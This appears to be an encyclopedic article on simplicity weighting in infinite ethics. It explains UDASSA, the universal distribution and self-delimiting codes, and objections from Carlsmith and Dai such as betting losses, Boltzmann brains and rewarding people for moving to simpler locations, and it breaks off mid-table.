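# Weighting observers by simplicity in infinite ethics: UDASSA and related proposals

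## Why infinite worlds need unequal weights, and where the weights come from

Infinite ethics is the part of moral philosophy that deals with worlds containing infinitely many people, or infinitely many of anything else that has value. Theories that judge an outcome by adding up everyone's welfare have trouble with such worlds, because the sum is infinite or does not exist. Simplicity weighting, one family of proposed solutions, multiplies the welfare at each location (a person, a moment of experience, a region of space) by a weight that shrinks as the location's shortest description gets longer. With a suitable way of writing descriptions, the weights add up to a finite number even when there are infinitely many locations. The mathematics comes from algorithmic information theory, which measures an object's complexity by the length of the shortest program that produces it. It entered ethics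 through UDASSA, a theory about which observer one should expect to be. Wei Dai proposed UDASSA in the late 1990s and later gave it up.

### Infinitarian paralysis

Suppose a world contains infinitely many people, each with a welfare of +1, and an act raises one of them to +2. The total goes from 1 + 1 + 1 + … to 2 + 1 + 1 + …, but both are the same infinity, because in cardinal arithmetic (the standard arithmetic of infinite quantities) adding a finite amount to an infinite one doesn't change it. Torturing a million of these people wouldn't change the total either. A theory that ranks acts by total welfare therefore has to rank all these acts as equal.

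Nick Bostrom (2011), in *Infinite Ethics*, calls this result infinitarian paralysis and regards it as fatal to any theory that cannot avoid it, since such a theory implies that it makes no moral difference whether someone causes a holocaust or prevents one. The problem also affects theories other than classical utilitarianism. Average welfare in an infinite population does not change when one person gains, and views that give extra weight to the badly off have the same problem. If a view combines concern for total welfare with special duties or prohibitions, only the duties and prohibitions can still guide action.

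A real infinite world would contain misery as well as happiness, so its total value may be undefined. Bostrom calls a world canonically infinite if, for some fixed amount ε above zero, infinitely many locations have a value of at least ε and infinitely many have a value of −ε or lower. The good then adds up to infinity and the bad to minus infinity, and the sum of the two is undefined. Joe Carlsmith's essay *On infinite ethics* gives the example of infinitely many people at +2 and infinitely many at −1. The running total depends on the order in which these people are counted, even though the people and their welfare stay the same. If the order +2, −1, −1 repeats, the total cycles through 2, 1 and 0 forever. If +2 and −1 alternate, it climbs to infinity, and if three −1s follow every +2, it falls to minus infinity.

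Nobody knows whether the universe is infinite. Tarsney and Wilkinson (2023), in *Longtermism in an Infinite World*, note that the influential but disputed inflationary picture in cosmology implies infinitely many locations of value. So do some versions of the standard model of an expanding universe, in which random fluctuations go on producing life forever. Even a small probability of an infinite world causes problems. Suppose someone gives a one-in-a-million chance to the world of infinitely many +1s and otherwise expects a finite world. Whether they save a life or let the person die, the expected total is one millionth of infinity plus a finite number, which is infinite. If the unlikely world is canonically infinite, both expectations are undefined. Setting the probability to exactly zero would avoid this, but then no evidence could ever count in favour of an infinite world.

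Carlsmith is less worried by paralysis than Bostrom is. In a world of infinitely many people, each with welfare 1, an agent can ignore the total and count only the welfare that an act adds, so raising ten people from 1 to 2 is worth 10. Tarsney and Wilkinson defend a principle of this kind, Sum of Differences, which subtracts one world's value from the other's at each location and adds up the results whenever that sum is well defined. The principle handles finite acts well, and they find that almost every proposal in the field agrees with it.

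However, it gives no answer when an act makes infinitely many locations better and infinitely many worse. Such acts may be fairly ordinary. Under evidential decision theory, people should consider what their choices indicate about the choices of others like them. Carlsmith points out that in an infinite universe, a person who gives $5,000 to save a life instead of taking a family holiday has evidence that infinitely many near-duplicates do the same. The differences then include infinitely many lives saved and infinitely many holidays lost, and their sum depends on the order of counting, as it did with the +2s and −1s. Bostrom similarly objects that even if we consider only the effects of our acts, a small probability of affecting infinitely many locations makes the expectations undefined again. Weights are attractive because they could give each whole world a finite total, which would settle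 all these cases.

### Why equal weights cannot give a finite total

Tarsney and Wilkinson separate two assumptions in the ordinary way of adding up welfare. Additivity means that the value of an outcome is a weighted sum of the values at its locations, and impartiality means that every location has the same weight. In a world with countably many people (one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on) the two cannot yield a finite positive total weight. The proof takes two lines:

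- Give everyone the same weight c. If c is above zero, the first n people together weigh n × c, which exceeds any limit as n grows, so the total is infinite.
- If c is zero, the total is zero.

Any finite positive total therefore needs steeply unequal weights. For any positive threshold, only finitely many people can have a weight at or above it. If the weights sum to 1, for example, at most a thousand people can have a weight of 1/1,000 or more, and at most a million can have a weight of 1/1,000,000 or more.

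The proof assumes that totals are ordinary real numbers. Bostrom examines using the hyperreals instead, an extension of the real numbers that contains infinite quantities of different sizes. A world of +1s then has the infinite value ω, and raising one person to +2 gives the larger value ω + 1. But the hyperreals require choosing a technical object called an "ultrafilter", and there are no ethical grounds for choosing one over another. Bostrom gives the example of a world whose values run 1, −2, 1, 1, −2, 1 and so on without end. Depending on the ultrafilter, it ranks as better than, worse than or exactly as good as a world in which every value is zero.

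Those who accept unequal weights still need a rule for assigning them. Economists often discount by time. Carlsmith (2022), in the thesis *A Stranger Priority?*, works through a discount that halves the weight at each step along an ordered list of locations. A world with value 1 at every location is then worth 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2, and a world with value 2 at every location is worth 4. In a spatially infinite universe, the discount would have to apply to distance as well as time. Bostrom cites Derek Parfit's remark that nobody thinks we may care less about the effects of our acts at some rate per yard. Such a discount is also centred on whoever is making the decision, so two people in different places would value the same world differently.

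Bostrom adds that values might grow along the list faster than the discount shrinks them, which would make the total infinite again. This second objection applies to every scheme of fixed weights that never reach zero, including weights based on simplicity, unless there is a cap on how much value one location can hold. Simplicity weights avoid the first objection because they depend on how hard a location is to describe, not on its distance from the person deciding.

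### Programs and the universal distribution

Computer science gives "hard to describe" an exact meaning. A program is a string of 0s and 1s, and a universal Turing machine is an abstract computer that can run any program. There are infinitely many such machines, and they differ in how long a program must be to produce a given output. Once one machine, U, is chosen, the description length of an object x, or Kolmogorov complexity, K(x), is the number of bits in the shortest program that makes U output x and stop.

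Hutter, Legg and Vitanyi (2007), in *Algorithmic probability*, use the example of a string of one hundred 1s. Fair coin tosses would produce it with probability 2^−100, or about one in 10^30, exactly the same as any other string of that length. Yet most people who saw it would suspect a simple mechanism behind it. The mathematician Ray Solomonoff turned this suspicion into a formula in the 1960s, and Leonid Levin later made it rigorous. Instead of tossing coins to produce the string itself, toss them to produce a program, and see what the program outputs. A particular program of n bits comes up with probability 2^−n. The weight of x is the sum over all the programs that output it:

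m(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|), taken over every program p with U(p) = x

Here |p| is the length of p in bits. This weighting is called the universal distribution. If some 30-bit program prints a hundred 1s, that program alone gives the string a weight of about one in a billion, far more than one in 10^30. Strings without any pattern have no such short program, so their weights stay very small.

Every string gets some weight, because there is always a program that spells it out. The shortest program for x alone contributes 2^−K(x), so m(x) is at least that large. *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness* (2021) explains Levin's coding theorem, by which m(x) is also at most a constant multiple of 2^−K(x). This means a string cannot get a large weight from many long programs unless it also has a short one. In practice people therefore treat the weight as 2^−K(x), and halve it for every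 extra bit of description. Hal Finney's *Summary of UDASSA* uses the same rule of thumb.

Nobody can compute these weights exactly, because that would require knowing which programs eventually stop, and Alan Turing proved that no general method can decide this. One can only approximate m(x) from below, by running more and more programs for longer and longer and adding a term each time one stops with output x. The weights also depend on U, but according to MathWorld's *Algorithmic Probability*, a different machine changes them by at most a constant factor.

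### Why programs must mark their own end

If every string counts as a program, the formula gives an infinite total weight. There are 2^n strings of n bits, each with weight 2^−n, so the strings of any one length have a total weight of 1. Adding the totals for lengths 1, 2, 3 and so on gives 1 + 1 + 1 + …, the kind of infinite sum the weights were meant to avoid.

*Machine Learning of the Prime Distribution* (2024) shows that even a single output can acquire infinite weight in this way. A program that outputs x can be padded at its end with a number k that the machine ignores. The padding adds about log₂ k bits, so the longer program weighs about 1/k as much as the original. The total weight of the padded versions is therefore roughly the original weight times 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which grows without limit.

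The remedy is to allow only self-delimiting programs, which mark their own end, so that no program is the beginning of another. If 10 is a program, then 100, 101 and all longer strings that start with 10 are not. The same paper compares this requirement to a rule that every document must close with an instruction that can appear nowhere else. A machine reading such a program bit by bit can detect the end without a blank space or stop symbol after it.

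Under this restriction the weights sum to at most 1, a result known as Kraft's inequality. In an endless sequence of coin tosses, the chance that the sequence begins with a given program of n bits is 2^−n. Since no program is the beginning of another, a sequence can begin with at most one of them. These events are therefore mutually exclusive, so their probabilities cannot add up to more than 1. For the universal distribution the sum is a little less than 1, because some sequences make the machine run forever without outputting anything.

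### A worked example: numbered rooms

Suppose an endless corridor has rooms numbered from 1, with one person in each. The Elias gamma code gives every room number a self-delimiting description. Each code word is the room number in binary, preceded by one fewer 0 than the number has binary digits. Five is 101 in binary, which has three digits, so its code word is 00101. A reader can tell where the word ends because the number of zeros before the first 1 equals the number of digits after it. A code word of n bits gives its room a weight of 2^−n.

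| Rooms | Code words | Bits | Weight of each room | Weight of the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 2–3 | 010, 011 | 3 | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| 4–7 | 00100 to 00111 | 5 | 1/32 | 1/8 |
| 8–15 | 0001000 to 0001111 | 7 | 1/128 | 1/16 |

Each group has twice as many rooms as the one before, and each room in it weighs a quarter as much, so the group's total weight is half that of the one before. The weights of all the groups add up to 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16 + … = 1. A room's weight is roughly proportional to the inverse square of its number. Room 1,000,000 has a 39-bit code word and a weight of about two in a trillion.

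With everyone at +1, the weighted total of the corridor is 1. Raising the person in room 5 to +2 adds 1/32, so the act now makes a difference. The mixed world, with people at +2 in the odd-numbered rooms and people at −1 in the even-numbered ones, also has a total. The odd rooms have a combined weight of 2/3 and the even rooms 1/3, so the total is 2 × 2/3 − 1/3 = 1, whatever the order of adding. The total does depend on which people occupy which rooms, and swapping the two groups changes it to 0. Small probabilities of infinite worlds also stop causing trouble if welfare is capped. If everyone's welfare is between −100 and 100, so is the weighted total of any corridor, and every expectation is finite.

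*On infinite ethics* contains a similar example with an error. Carlsmith numbers the rooms from 0 in plain binary and gives them weights of 1/4, 1/4, 1/8, 1/8, 1/16 and so on, which are supposed to sum to 1. Rooms 0 and 1 contribute 1/2. The two rooms with two-digit numbers contribute 1/4, the four with three digits contribute 1/4, the eight with four digits contribute 1/4, and so on, so the sum is infinite. Plain binary allows this because it is not self-delimiting, since 1 is the beginning of 10 and of 100. The error doesn't undermine the general idea, because the gamma code fixes it, though with longer descriptions and weights that fall faster.

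*On Universal Codes for Integers* (Allison, Konagurthu and Schmidt, 2019) compares several alternatives to the gamma code, each of which implies its own probability distribution over the whole numbers. A universal Turing machine can do more than any of these codes because its programs can exploit patterns in a number. Room 10^100 has a 665-bit gamma code word, but a program can specify it as "ten to the power of a hundred", which is much shorter in most programming languages. Under the universal distribution, that room can outweigh almost all of its neighbours and many rooms with smaller numbers.

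## How UDASSA gives the observers in an infinite universe a finite total weight

The rooms in an endless corridor can have a finite total weight if rooms whose numbers take more bits to write down get less weight. UDASSA, short for "universal distribution plus absolute self-selection assumption", applies the same reasoning to observer-moments, which are stretches of one observer's experience too short to contain any noticeable change. The universal distribution gives every observer-moment a weight, and these weights together are the measure. Under the absolute self-selection assumption, a person should expect to be a given observer-moment in proportion to its weight.

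### Origins

In January 1998 Wei Dai started the everything-list, an email list about the idea that all possible universes exist. In *ANNOUNCE: the "everything" mailing list*, Dai (1998) suggested topics such as whether, before observing anything about the universe, one should expect there to be infinitely many observers. That June, in *possibilities for I and Q*, Dai (1998) listed four ways of assigning probabilities to observer-moments. One, which is essentially UDASSA without the name, was to encode each observer-moment as a binary string and use the string's weight under the universal distribution.

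The cryptographer Hal Finney took up the idea on the list. In *UD + ASSA*, Finney (2005) reduced it to the principle that you are more likely to be "a high measure information object". He admitted that this seems to allow that you could be a table or the number 3, and proposed comparing only objects similar to ourselves.

The computer scientist Paul Christiano later reached the same theory independently. According to Issa Rice's wiki page *UDASSA*, Christiano published it on 2 April 2011, learned of the earlier version from a comment by Dai, and posted a fuller account nine days later. By then Dai had abandoned the theory, having argued in *against UD+ASSA, part 1* that choices should depend on the measure of their outcomes rather than the measure of the person choosing.

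### A world and a pointer

Giving an experience a weight first requires turning it into a string of bits. Rice imagines scanning a brain at one instant and storing the scan in some standard format. The observer-moment's weight is then the weight the universal distribution gives that string.

A program could spell out the scan bit by bit. In *Summary of UDASSA*, however, Finney suspects that most of the weight comes from programs with two parts. One part describes a world, for example by giving its physical laws and starting state. The other part is a pointer, which finds the observer-moment inside that world and outputs it. If the world takes w bits to describe and the pointer takes x bits, the program contributes

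2^−(w + x) = 2^−w × 2^−x

to the weight of the observer-moment. Different worlds may contain the same experience, perhaps because they differ only in a galaxy that nobody has looked at, and then their contributions add up.

Finney roughly estimated that picking out a brain-sized volume in the visible universe takes about 300 bits. A complete pointer must also specify the time and translate particle physics into neural activity, but Finney thought it might still need fewer than 1,000 bits. The scan would take gigabytes at least, and one gigabyte is eight billion bits. So if the laws of physics and the starting state have reasonably short descriptions, a program that spells out the scan has negligible weight compared with one that computes the world and points to the brain.

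A tiny program that counts 1, 2, 3 and so on forever will eventually print a number whose binary digits encode your present experience. Finney (1999), in *Re: consciousness based on information or computation?*, noted that we should perhaps conclude that we are products of such a program. Dai's solution was to include the length of the pointer needed to find that number in the list, which is about as many bits as the number itself.

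In familiar cases the weights agree with common sense. If someone is copied, the two copies share a world and have pointers of about equal length, so Christiano gives them about equal weight. Observers who see a coin land heads also get about the same weight as those who see tails, because recording either result takes the same number of bits.

However, the division into world and pointer is an assumption. Carlsmith, who calls the pointer a "claw", divides this assumption into two claims. The first is that the shortest programs make the machine simulate a world and then extract someone's observations. The second is that the world and the pointer occupy separate stretches of the program's bits, so one can hold w fixed and compare observers by x alone.

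Carlsmith finds the claim about the machine more plausible than the claim about the layout, but sees little argument for either. Writing down physics and a location probably does take fewer bits than writing out a person's observations directly. But these are only the first two methods that come to mind, and there may be many others. A shorter program might also use the same bits twice. If the string s describes the world, a brief instruction to read s again as a coordinate would specify one location in that world with very few extra bits, however long its coordinate is. Christiano has told Carlsmith that he doesn't straightforwardly endorse the assumption either.

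The finite total doesn't depend on this assumption. The weights of all self-delimiting programs sum to at most 1, whatever the programs' internal structure, so the weights of all observer-moments do too. But without the assumption, it is hard to say which observers have more weight.

### Why weighting whole worlds is not enough

A simpler scheme would apply description length only to worlds, and give every person the full weight of their world. Dai considered this in 1998 and rejected it immediately, because simple worlds with enormous populations would dominate. The total may not even be finite. Suppose that for every k there is a world with a k-bit description that holds 4^k people. Together, the people in that world weigh

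2^−k × 4^k = 2^k

The world with a 10-bit description contributes 1,024, the one with a 20-bit description contributes more than a million, and the sum over all description lengths k diverges. Populations could grow even faster, because a program needs only a few extra bits to raise a population from 10^100 to 10^1000.

Another scheme on Dai's list divides each world's weight equally among its inhabitants. The people in world k then weigh 2^−k in total, and the sum over all worlds is finite. However, this works only for finite populations, since infinitely many people cannot have equal shares of a finite positive weight. It also requires counting observers, so deciding whether insects are observers would change everyone else's share. Dai thought weighting the strings directly had the advantage that the results depend less on such decisions. Christiano (2011), in *Anthropics in a Tegmark Multiverse*,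 similarly contrasts applying complexity to experiences themselves with the usual practice of using complexity to choose a universe and some other principle to choose among its inhabitants.

UDASSA uses pointers to divide a world's weight among its inhabitants, so it doesn't need to count them. Since the weights of self-delimiting pointers sum to at most 1, the inhabitants of world k have a total weight of at most 2^−k. If all 4^k of them had equally long pointers, each pointer would need at least 2k bits.

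### Positions in an infinite universe

An infinite universe can have a short description, just as a short program can count forever. Christiano argues that this doesn't give its inhabitants short descriptions, because a program must also specify where each one is. He gives the example of an observer whose experiences occur a 56-digit number of steps after a natural starting time. That number has 185 digits in binary, and its gamma code word has 369 bits. Unless the number has a pattern that lets a program describe it more briefly, the part of the program that locates the observer has to contain roughly that much information.

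Only finitely many pointers are short, so all but finitely many observers in an infinite universe need long ones. The combined weight of a world's inhabitants is at most 2^−w, even if there are infinitely many of them.

Measuring positions requires a starting point. Dai (1999), in *Re: reasoning under computational limitations*, proposed the Big Bang in an exchange with Nick Bostrom. Bostrom objected that any choice seems arbitrary to someone who doesn't know where they are, and that infinitely many points could count as the nearest to the Big Bang. Dai compared the preferred point to a physical constant, which is somewhat arbitrary but has to be part of a complete theory. This reply doesn't fully settle the matter, because the Big Bang has no centre in a spatially infinite universe, so it provides a starting time but no starting place. A program that computes such a universe must process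 its regions in some order, which provides a starting place, but the universe's inhabitants couldn't identify it.

Rice points out the odd consequence that people's weight may change from one moment to the next as they move closer to the starting point or further from it, although they feel no different. Dai (1999), in the same discussion as Finney's counting program, had accepted that people cannot directly experience their measure.

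### Boltzmann brains

Infinite time creates a further problem. Many scientists expect the universe to end in heat death, a state in which particles drift without order. If this state lasts forever, particles will occasionally come together by chance to form a working brain with false memories. *Boltzmann brains and cognitive instability* (Elga 2025) defines a Boltzmann brain as a conscious, randomly formed configuration of matter. Some theories that cosmologists take seriously imply that a great many of these brains are duplicates of you. If every duplicate counts equally, you should be confident that you are a Boltzmann brain. Elga explains that this confidence undermines itself, because if you were a Boltzmann brain, your apparent evidence about cosmology would be random too.

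David Matolcsi argued in 2026 that UDASSA solves the problem of Boltzmann brains because they are too hard to locate. The wait for a copy of a particular brain grows exponentially with the number of atoms in it. If the wait is about 2^N steps, where N is comparable to the number of atoms (roughly 10^26 for a human brain), writing down the date takes about N bits. With the gamma code, all dates from step 2^N onwards have a combined weight of 2^−N. Infinitely many Boltzmann brains would then weigh almost nothing compared with one ordinary brain, whose pointer might take less than a thousand bits.

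Kaarel, a reader of Matolcsi's essay, found a much shorter pointer. A program can locate the ordinary brain and then search for the first copy of it after heat death. The program doesn't need to contain the date, just as "ten to the power of a hundred" identifies a room without listing every digit of its number. If the search instruction takes c bits, the Boltzmann copy has at least 2^−c times the weight of the original, however late it appears. Adding a self-delimiting number to the program lets it locate the second copy, the third and so on. The weights of these numbers sum to at most 1, so all the copies reached in this way have a total weight of at most about 2^−c times that of the original.

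Matolcsi accepted the correction. The penalty may be only a constant factor; Matolcsi's example is 2^−20, or about one in a million. That would still leave you far from near-certain that you are a Boltzmann brain. Matolcsi adds that you can do little for your Boltzmann copies, so they should hardly affect your decisions. However, the size of the factor depends on the machine. If a machine searched the heat-death period by default and needed extra bits to exclude it, it would favour the Boltzmann brains, and no amount of further observation would remove the bias.

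### Programs that describe probability distributions

In the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, every possible outcome of a quantum event occurs in some branch of the universe, so a pointer also has to specify a branch. Finney worried that this would make the pointer far longer than the brain scan. A program that spelled out the scan would then have more weight than one that computed our universe.

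Matolcsi raises the related concern that if only short descriptions matter, we should expect the seemingly random results of quantum experiments to come from a short pseudo-random algorithm. We should also expect a physical constant with no visible pattern to have a short formula. Nothing we have observed rules this out, but Matolcsi finds it suspicious that a theory of observers implies it.

Matolcsi's solution is to let programs describe probability distributions over observer-moments instead of single ones. If program p describes the distribution P_p, the weight of observer-moment o is

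Σ 2^(−|p|) × P_p(o), taken over every such program p

The probabilities in each distribution sum to at most 1, so the total weight is still at most 1. One short program can now cover all the quantum branches with the probabilities that physics assigns them. Each branch gets only a tiny share, but branches without a simple pattern together get most of the program's weight, so it's no surprise to be in one.

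Letting programs describe distributions is a smaller change than it looks. Suppose a program begins with c bits that tell the machine to read exactly 100 more bits and treat them as the results of 100 coin tosses. Each of the 2^100 possible versions has a weight of 2^−(c + 100), so their total weight is 2^−c, the same as that of a c-bit program that described the distribution. When a reader objected in 2011 that UDASSA makes long runs of heads too likely, Christiano similarly replied that random processes have a total weight comparable to that of deterministic ones. Matolcsi suspects that the people who popularised UDASSA may have meant the version with distributions all along.

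The argument about Boltzmann brains does change, because they are no longer too hard to locate as a group. A uniform distribution over the first 100 billion years has a short description and includes ordinary brains. A uniform distribution over a vastly longer period can also have a short description, and nearly all the brains in it are Boltzmann brains. Both distributions therefore have substantial weight.

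Matolcsi instead relies on the fact that almost all of them experience chaotic noise. The distribution over the longer period therefore gives an astronomically smaller share of its weight to an orderly experience like yours. But a version of Kaarel's pointer still works. "Choose an ordinary brain from the first 100 billion years, then go to its first copy after heat death" describes a distribution over copies with orderly experiences, and needs only a constant number of extra bits.

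### Carlsmith's bets

Carlsmith's main objection to using the weights as probabilities concerns people who differ only in their location. Suppose God creates a million identical people, all called Joe, in white rooms numbered from 1 to 1,000,000. You know you are one of them. Most people would say you are equally likely to be any of them.

Carlsmith considers a machine whose programs come from tossing a three-sided coin, with sides for 0, 1 and "stop". Each extra bit divides a program's weight by 3. The stop symbol marks the end of a program, so room numbers can be written in plain binary and their weights still have a finite sum. If the pointer is the room number, room 1 takes one bit and room 10 takes four, because ten is 1010 in binary. You are therefore 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 times as likely to be the Joe in room 1 as the Joe in room 10. Room 1,000,000 takes 20 bits, so you are more than a billion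 times as likely to be in room 1 as in that room.

Carlsmith calls this "soul magnetism", as if God threw souls into the world at random and the Joe in room 1 attracted 27 for every one that went to the Joe in room 10. Yet the two Joes have identical brains and are equally real, and it is hard to see why the length of a binary number should affect which of them you are.

Suppose God puts you to sleep and wakes you once in room 1 and once in room 2, with no memory of any other waking. You care only about your present self. The number 2 is 10 in binary, one bit longer than 1, so your probabilities are 75% for room 1 and 25% for room 2. Someone offers you a bet that pays you $30 if you are in room 1 but loses you $70 if you are in room 2. The expected gain is 0.75 × $30 − 0.25 × $70 = $5, so you accept. The same reasoning applies at each waking, so you accept in both rooms and are certain to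 lose $40 in total. If the rooms had been numbered 0 and 1, the probabilities would have been equal and you would have refused.

Carlsmith acknowledges that room numbers are an exaggerated simplification of pointers, but doubts that real pointers would make the differences in weight smaller, as a defender of UDASSA might hope, because telling many people apart takes many bits and each bit has a large effect. Smaller differences would also weaken one of UDASSA's advantages.

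Suppose a fair coin decides whether God creates a million Joes or infinitely many. Under a rule that favours worlds in proportion to the number of people in your situation, you become certain that there are infinitely many, but you cannot then divide your probability among them. With gamma-code weights, the rooms beyond number 1,000,000 have only about a millionth of the total weight, so the infinite world is barely more probable than the finite one. If the weights fell more slowly, the extra people would count for more, and their number would again be strong evidence about what the universe is like.

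The best defence of unequal probabilities is that infinite worlds require them. As Dai told Bostrom in 1999, you cannot be equally likely to be each of infinitely many observers. Carlsmith agrees that something like soul magnetism seems necessary to give each of infinitely many Joes a well-behaved probability. Using equal probabilities in finite worlds and unequal ones in infinite worlds would avoid the two-room bet, but then nobody could compare rooms 1 and 2 without first knowing whether the corridor ends.

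The same loss can arise without UDASSA, because any difference in probability between two copies makes them vulnerable to such a bet. If the probabilities are 51% and 49%, self-interested copies will each accept a bet that pays $100 in the likelier room and costs $102 in the other, and together they will lose $2. Infinitely many copies can't all have equal probabilities that sum to one, so every probability distribution over them leaves some pair open to a loss of this kind. But the need for unequal probabilities is no reason to favour the rooms with the shortest numbers.

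## What happens when the weights are used as moral weights

The bets that cost identical copies money all use the weights as probabilities of being one observer or another. Wei Dai gave up UDASSA for a different reason. In the 2007 posts titled *against UD+ASSA*, Dai argued that choices should depend on the weights of their outcomes. On that view, the weights can express how much someone cares about each outcome.

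### Dai's die game

A mad scientist has scanned your brain, destroying it, and uploaded you to a computer you cannot escape. The scientist will support your spouse and children if you correctly guess whether a fair ten-sided die, numbered 0 to 9, landed on 0. If it did, the scientist makes 90 copies of you before you answer, so 91 of you are running. All 91 are identical and deterministic, so they give the same answer.

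The ten possible results contain 100 copies of you, 91 of them in the world where the die landed on 0. If every copy has equal weight, then under the absolute self-selection assumption you should be 91% confident of a 0. But answering "no" supports your family in nine of the ten results, and answering "yes" in only one. Dai would answer "no", because the number of copies doesn't affect whether the family gets the money.

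Some readers replied that 91% can still be the right probability. The family receives support once per result, however many copies earn it, so "no" can be the better answer even for a copy that is fairly sure of a 0. If each copy that guessed correctly won its own prize, answering "yes" would win 91 prizes across the ten results and answering "no" would win 9.

Another reader doubted that the universal distribution gives 91%. Picking out one of 91 copies takes about 6.5 extra bits, so each copy would weigh about 1/91 as much as the single person in any of the other results. All 91 together would then weigh about as much as that one person, and the probability of a 0 would stay at 10%. The game is therefore a better argument against counting copies equally than against simplicity weights. Dai's distinction still holds whenever copying raises a person's weight. Dai thinks people overlook the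 distinction because nobody has yet been able to copy a mind, so the weight of the person choosing and the weight of the outcomes have always been proportional.

### Weights as a measure of care

In *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?*, Dai sets out four ways to interpret the weights that people give to possible worlds:

- Only one world is real, and the weights are beliefs about which one.
- All the worlds are real, and the weights are beliefs about which one you are in.
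- Some worlds are more real than others, and the weights say how real each one is.
- All the worlds are real, and the weights say how much you care about each one.

The four interpretations can't be told apart by calculation, because standard decision theory multiplies each outcome's weight by its utility whatever the weight represents. An outcome with a weight of 1/4 and a utility of 8 contributes 2, whether the 1/4 is a probability or a degree of care. Dai leans towards the last interpretation, degree of care, because the weights look arbitrary under all four and people are allowed to have arbitrary values. But Dai concedes that this may only add another hard problem about values to the existing ones.

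One reader asked why people shouldn't then care only about worlds where everything turns out the way they want. Another participant in the discussion answered that people do care about the other worlds and want to improve them, and that deciding to ignore those worlds would be like deciding to give everything infinite utility.

Carlsmith cites Paul Christiano and Scott Garrabrant for the idea that simpler locations should have ethical priority. In its most radical form, the care interpretation drops the claim that simple worlds are more real or more likely. People who accept this form still prepare for an orderly future because worlds with such a future matter more to them.

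A difficulty is that the same reasoning could defend almost any belief. In a large enough universe, some solar systems contain a teapot in orbit between Mars and Jupiter. Someone could act as if ours does, on the grounds that they care mostly about their copies in those solar systems. The care interpretation can explain why a person with simplicity-based values acts as if the world is simple, but the world's apparent simplicity is not evidence for that interpretation.

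### Simplicity-weighted utilitarianism

Carlsmith had heard people in the San Francisco Bay Area discuss a moral theory along these lines, but could not find it written up. *On infinite ethics* calls it simplicity-weighted utilitarianism. The value of a world is

V = Σ w(n) × u(n), taken over every location n

where u(n) is the welfare at location n and w(n) is the location's simplicity weight. In ordinary total utilitarianism, every w(n) is 1.

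As with the numbered rooms, V is finite if the welfare at every location stays within the same fixed limit. Raising the welfare at location n by d raises V by w(n) × d, which is always more than zero, so infinitarian paralysis disappears.

Giving each world a number also lets an agent calculate expected values in the usual way. Carlsmith points out that a ranking of infinite worlds from best to worst would not be enough for real choices, which are between different probabilities of worlds.

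The theory also gives an answer when infinitely many near-duplicates each give up a family holiday and donate the money to save a life, because the lives saved and the holidays lost both have finite weighted totals. But the answer depends partly on whether the people saved have locations that are simpler to describe than those of the people who stay at home, which seems irrelevant to whether the donation is worthwhile.

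Carlsmith's illustrative weights have an infinite sum, but all of his objections also apply to the gamma-code weights of the numbered rooms. Room 1 has a weight of 1/2, rooms 2 and 3 have 1/8 each, and rooms 4 to 7 have 1/32 each.

### Welfare without an upper limit

The total is finite only if welfare doesn't grow too quickly along the corridor. Suppose the person in room 1 has a welfare of 2, those in rooms 2 and 3 have 8, those in rooms 4 to 7 have 32, and so on. Everyone's welfare is then 1 divided by their weight, so each person contributes exactly 1 and V is 1 + 1 + 1 + …. If everyone's welfare were a million times higher, each person would contribute a million, but V would still be infinite. The theory therefore doesn't count the change as an improvement, although everyone has gained.

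Defenders can reply that the locations should be observer-moments instead of whole lives. A life can last for any finite time, but perhaps there is a limit to how much pleasure or pain a single moment can contain. Or perhaps more intense moments are possible but take correspondingly more bits to specify. Carlsmith, who credits Christiano with discussing this reply, regards it as a dodge. Other philosophers in infinite ethics routinely consider worlds with welfare levels of 1, 2, 3 and so on, and Carlsmith doubts that anyone knows how much pleasure or pain an experience can contain.

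Even if intense moments take more bits to specify, the extra bits may not offset their welfare, because enormous numbers can have short descriptions. If a moment with a welfare of 10^1000 had a 1,000-bit description, its weight would be about 10^−301, and it would contribute about 10^699 to V. Adding a few bits could raise the exponent from a thousand to a million. So description length alone doesn't keep the total finite, and the theory also needs a limit on the welfare of a moment. Human brains may well have such a limit, but a moral theory that depends on it gives no answer for worlds without one.

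### Moving people to simpler locations

Three people with a welfare of +1 live in rooms 100 to 102, and every other room is empty. Their rooms have 13-bit code words, so each person has a weight of 1/8,192 and V is 3/8,192. If they move to rooms 1 to 3 and nothing else about their lives changes, V rises to 3/4, which is 2,048 times as much. By this measure, moving them does more good than raising each person's welfare from 1 to 2,000 in their original rooms.

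The same happens on a larger scale if an infinite corridor has one happy person in every millionth room. With gamma-code weights, V is about three trillionths. If everyone moves up to fill every room, V becomes 1, although no one has been added and no one is happier.

Carlsmith makes a similar complaint about expansionism, a rival approach that compares the welfare inside ever-larger regions of space and time. Under expansionism, pulling infinitely many happy planets an inch closer together would justify adding any finite number of hellish worlds. But in *On infinite ethics*, he considers simplicity weighting worse in one respect, because it rewards such rearrangements even when only a handful of people exist.

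Those who think the weights measure how real something is can accept this result. For them, moving the three people creates more happy experience, much as adding happy people would, even if the three don't notice. This fits Dai's earlier view that people cannot directly experience their measure. But in a world with only three people, it is hard to say what there is more of after the move.

Using simplicity weights only in infinite worlds would again make the answer depend on whether the corridor ends, even if the move affects no one further along it.

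### A few happy people against infinite suffering

If everyone in rooms 1 to 3 is at +1 and everyone else is at −1, the three happy people contribute 3/4 and the infinitely many unhappy people contribute −1/4, so V is 1/2. The theory therefore ranks this world above an empty one. Carlsmith gives nearly the same example, with four happy people contributing 3/4.

On this theory, moving one happy person to the next room can justify creating infinitely many miserable people. Suppose the only person in the corridor lives in room 2 at +1, so V is 1/8. Moving that person to room 1 raises V to 1/2. Filling rooms 4 and up with people at −1 then lowers V to 1/4, which is still twice its original value. Carlsmith discusses the same kind of trade with weights that halve at each step, and considers it ethically out of the question.

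Weights that fall more slowly would not remove the problem. They would only increase the number of happy people needed to outweigh infinitely many suffering ones. If the weights are positive and sum to 1, the running total over rooms 1, 2, 3 and so on approaches 1, so it passes 1/2 at some room. The people up to that room, all at +1, then outweigh everyone beyond it at −1. The same argument works for worse suffering if the first group is larger. With gamma-code weights, rooms 1 to 127 have a total weight of 127/128, so 127 people at +1 outweigh infinitely many people at −100.

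### Changes that benefit everyone

Simplicity weighting can also rank a change as bad even though everyone gains from it. Suppose P lives in room 1 with welfare 1, and Q lives in room 4 with welfare 0. They swap rooms, and each gains 0.1.

| | Before the swap | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
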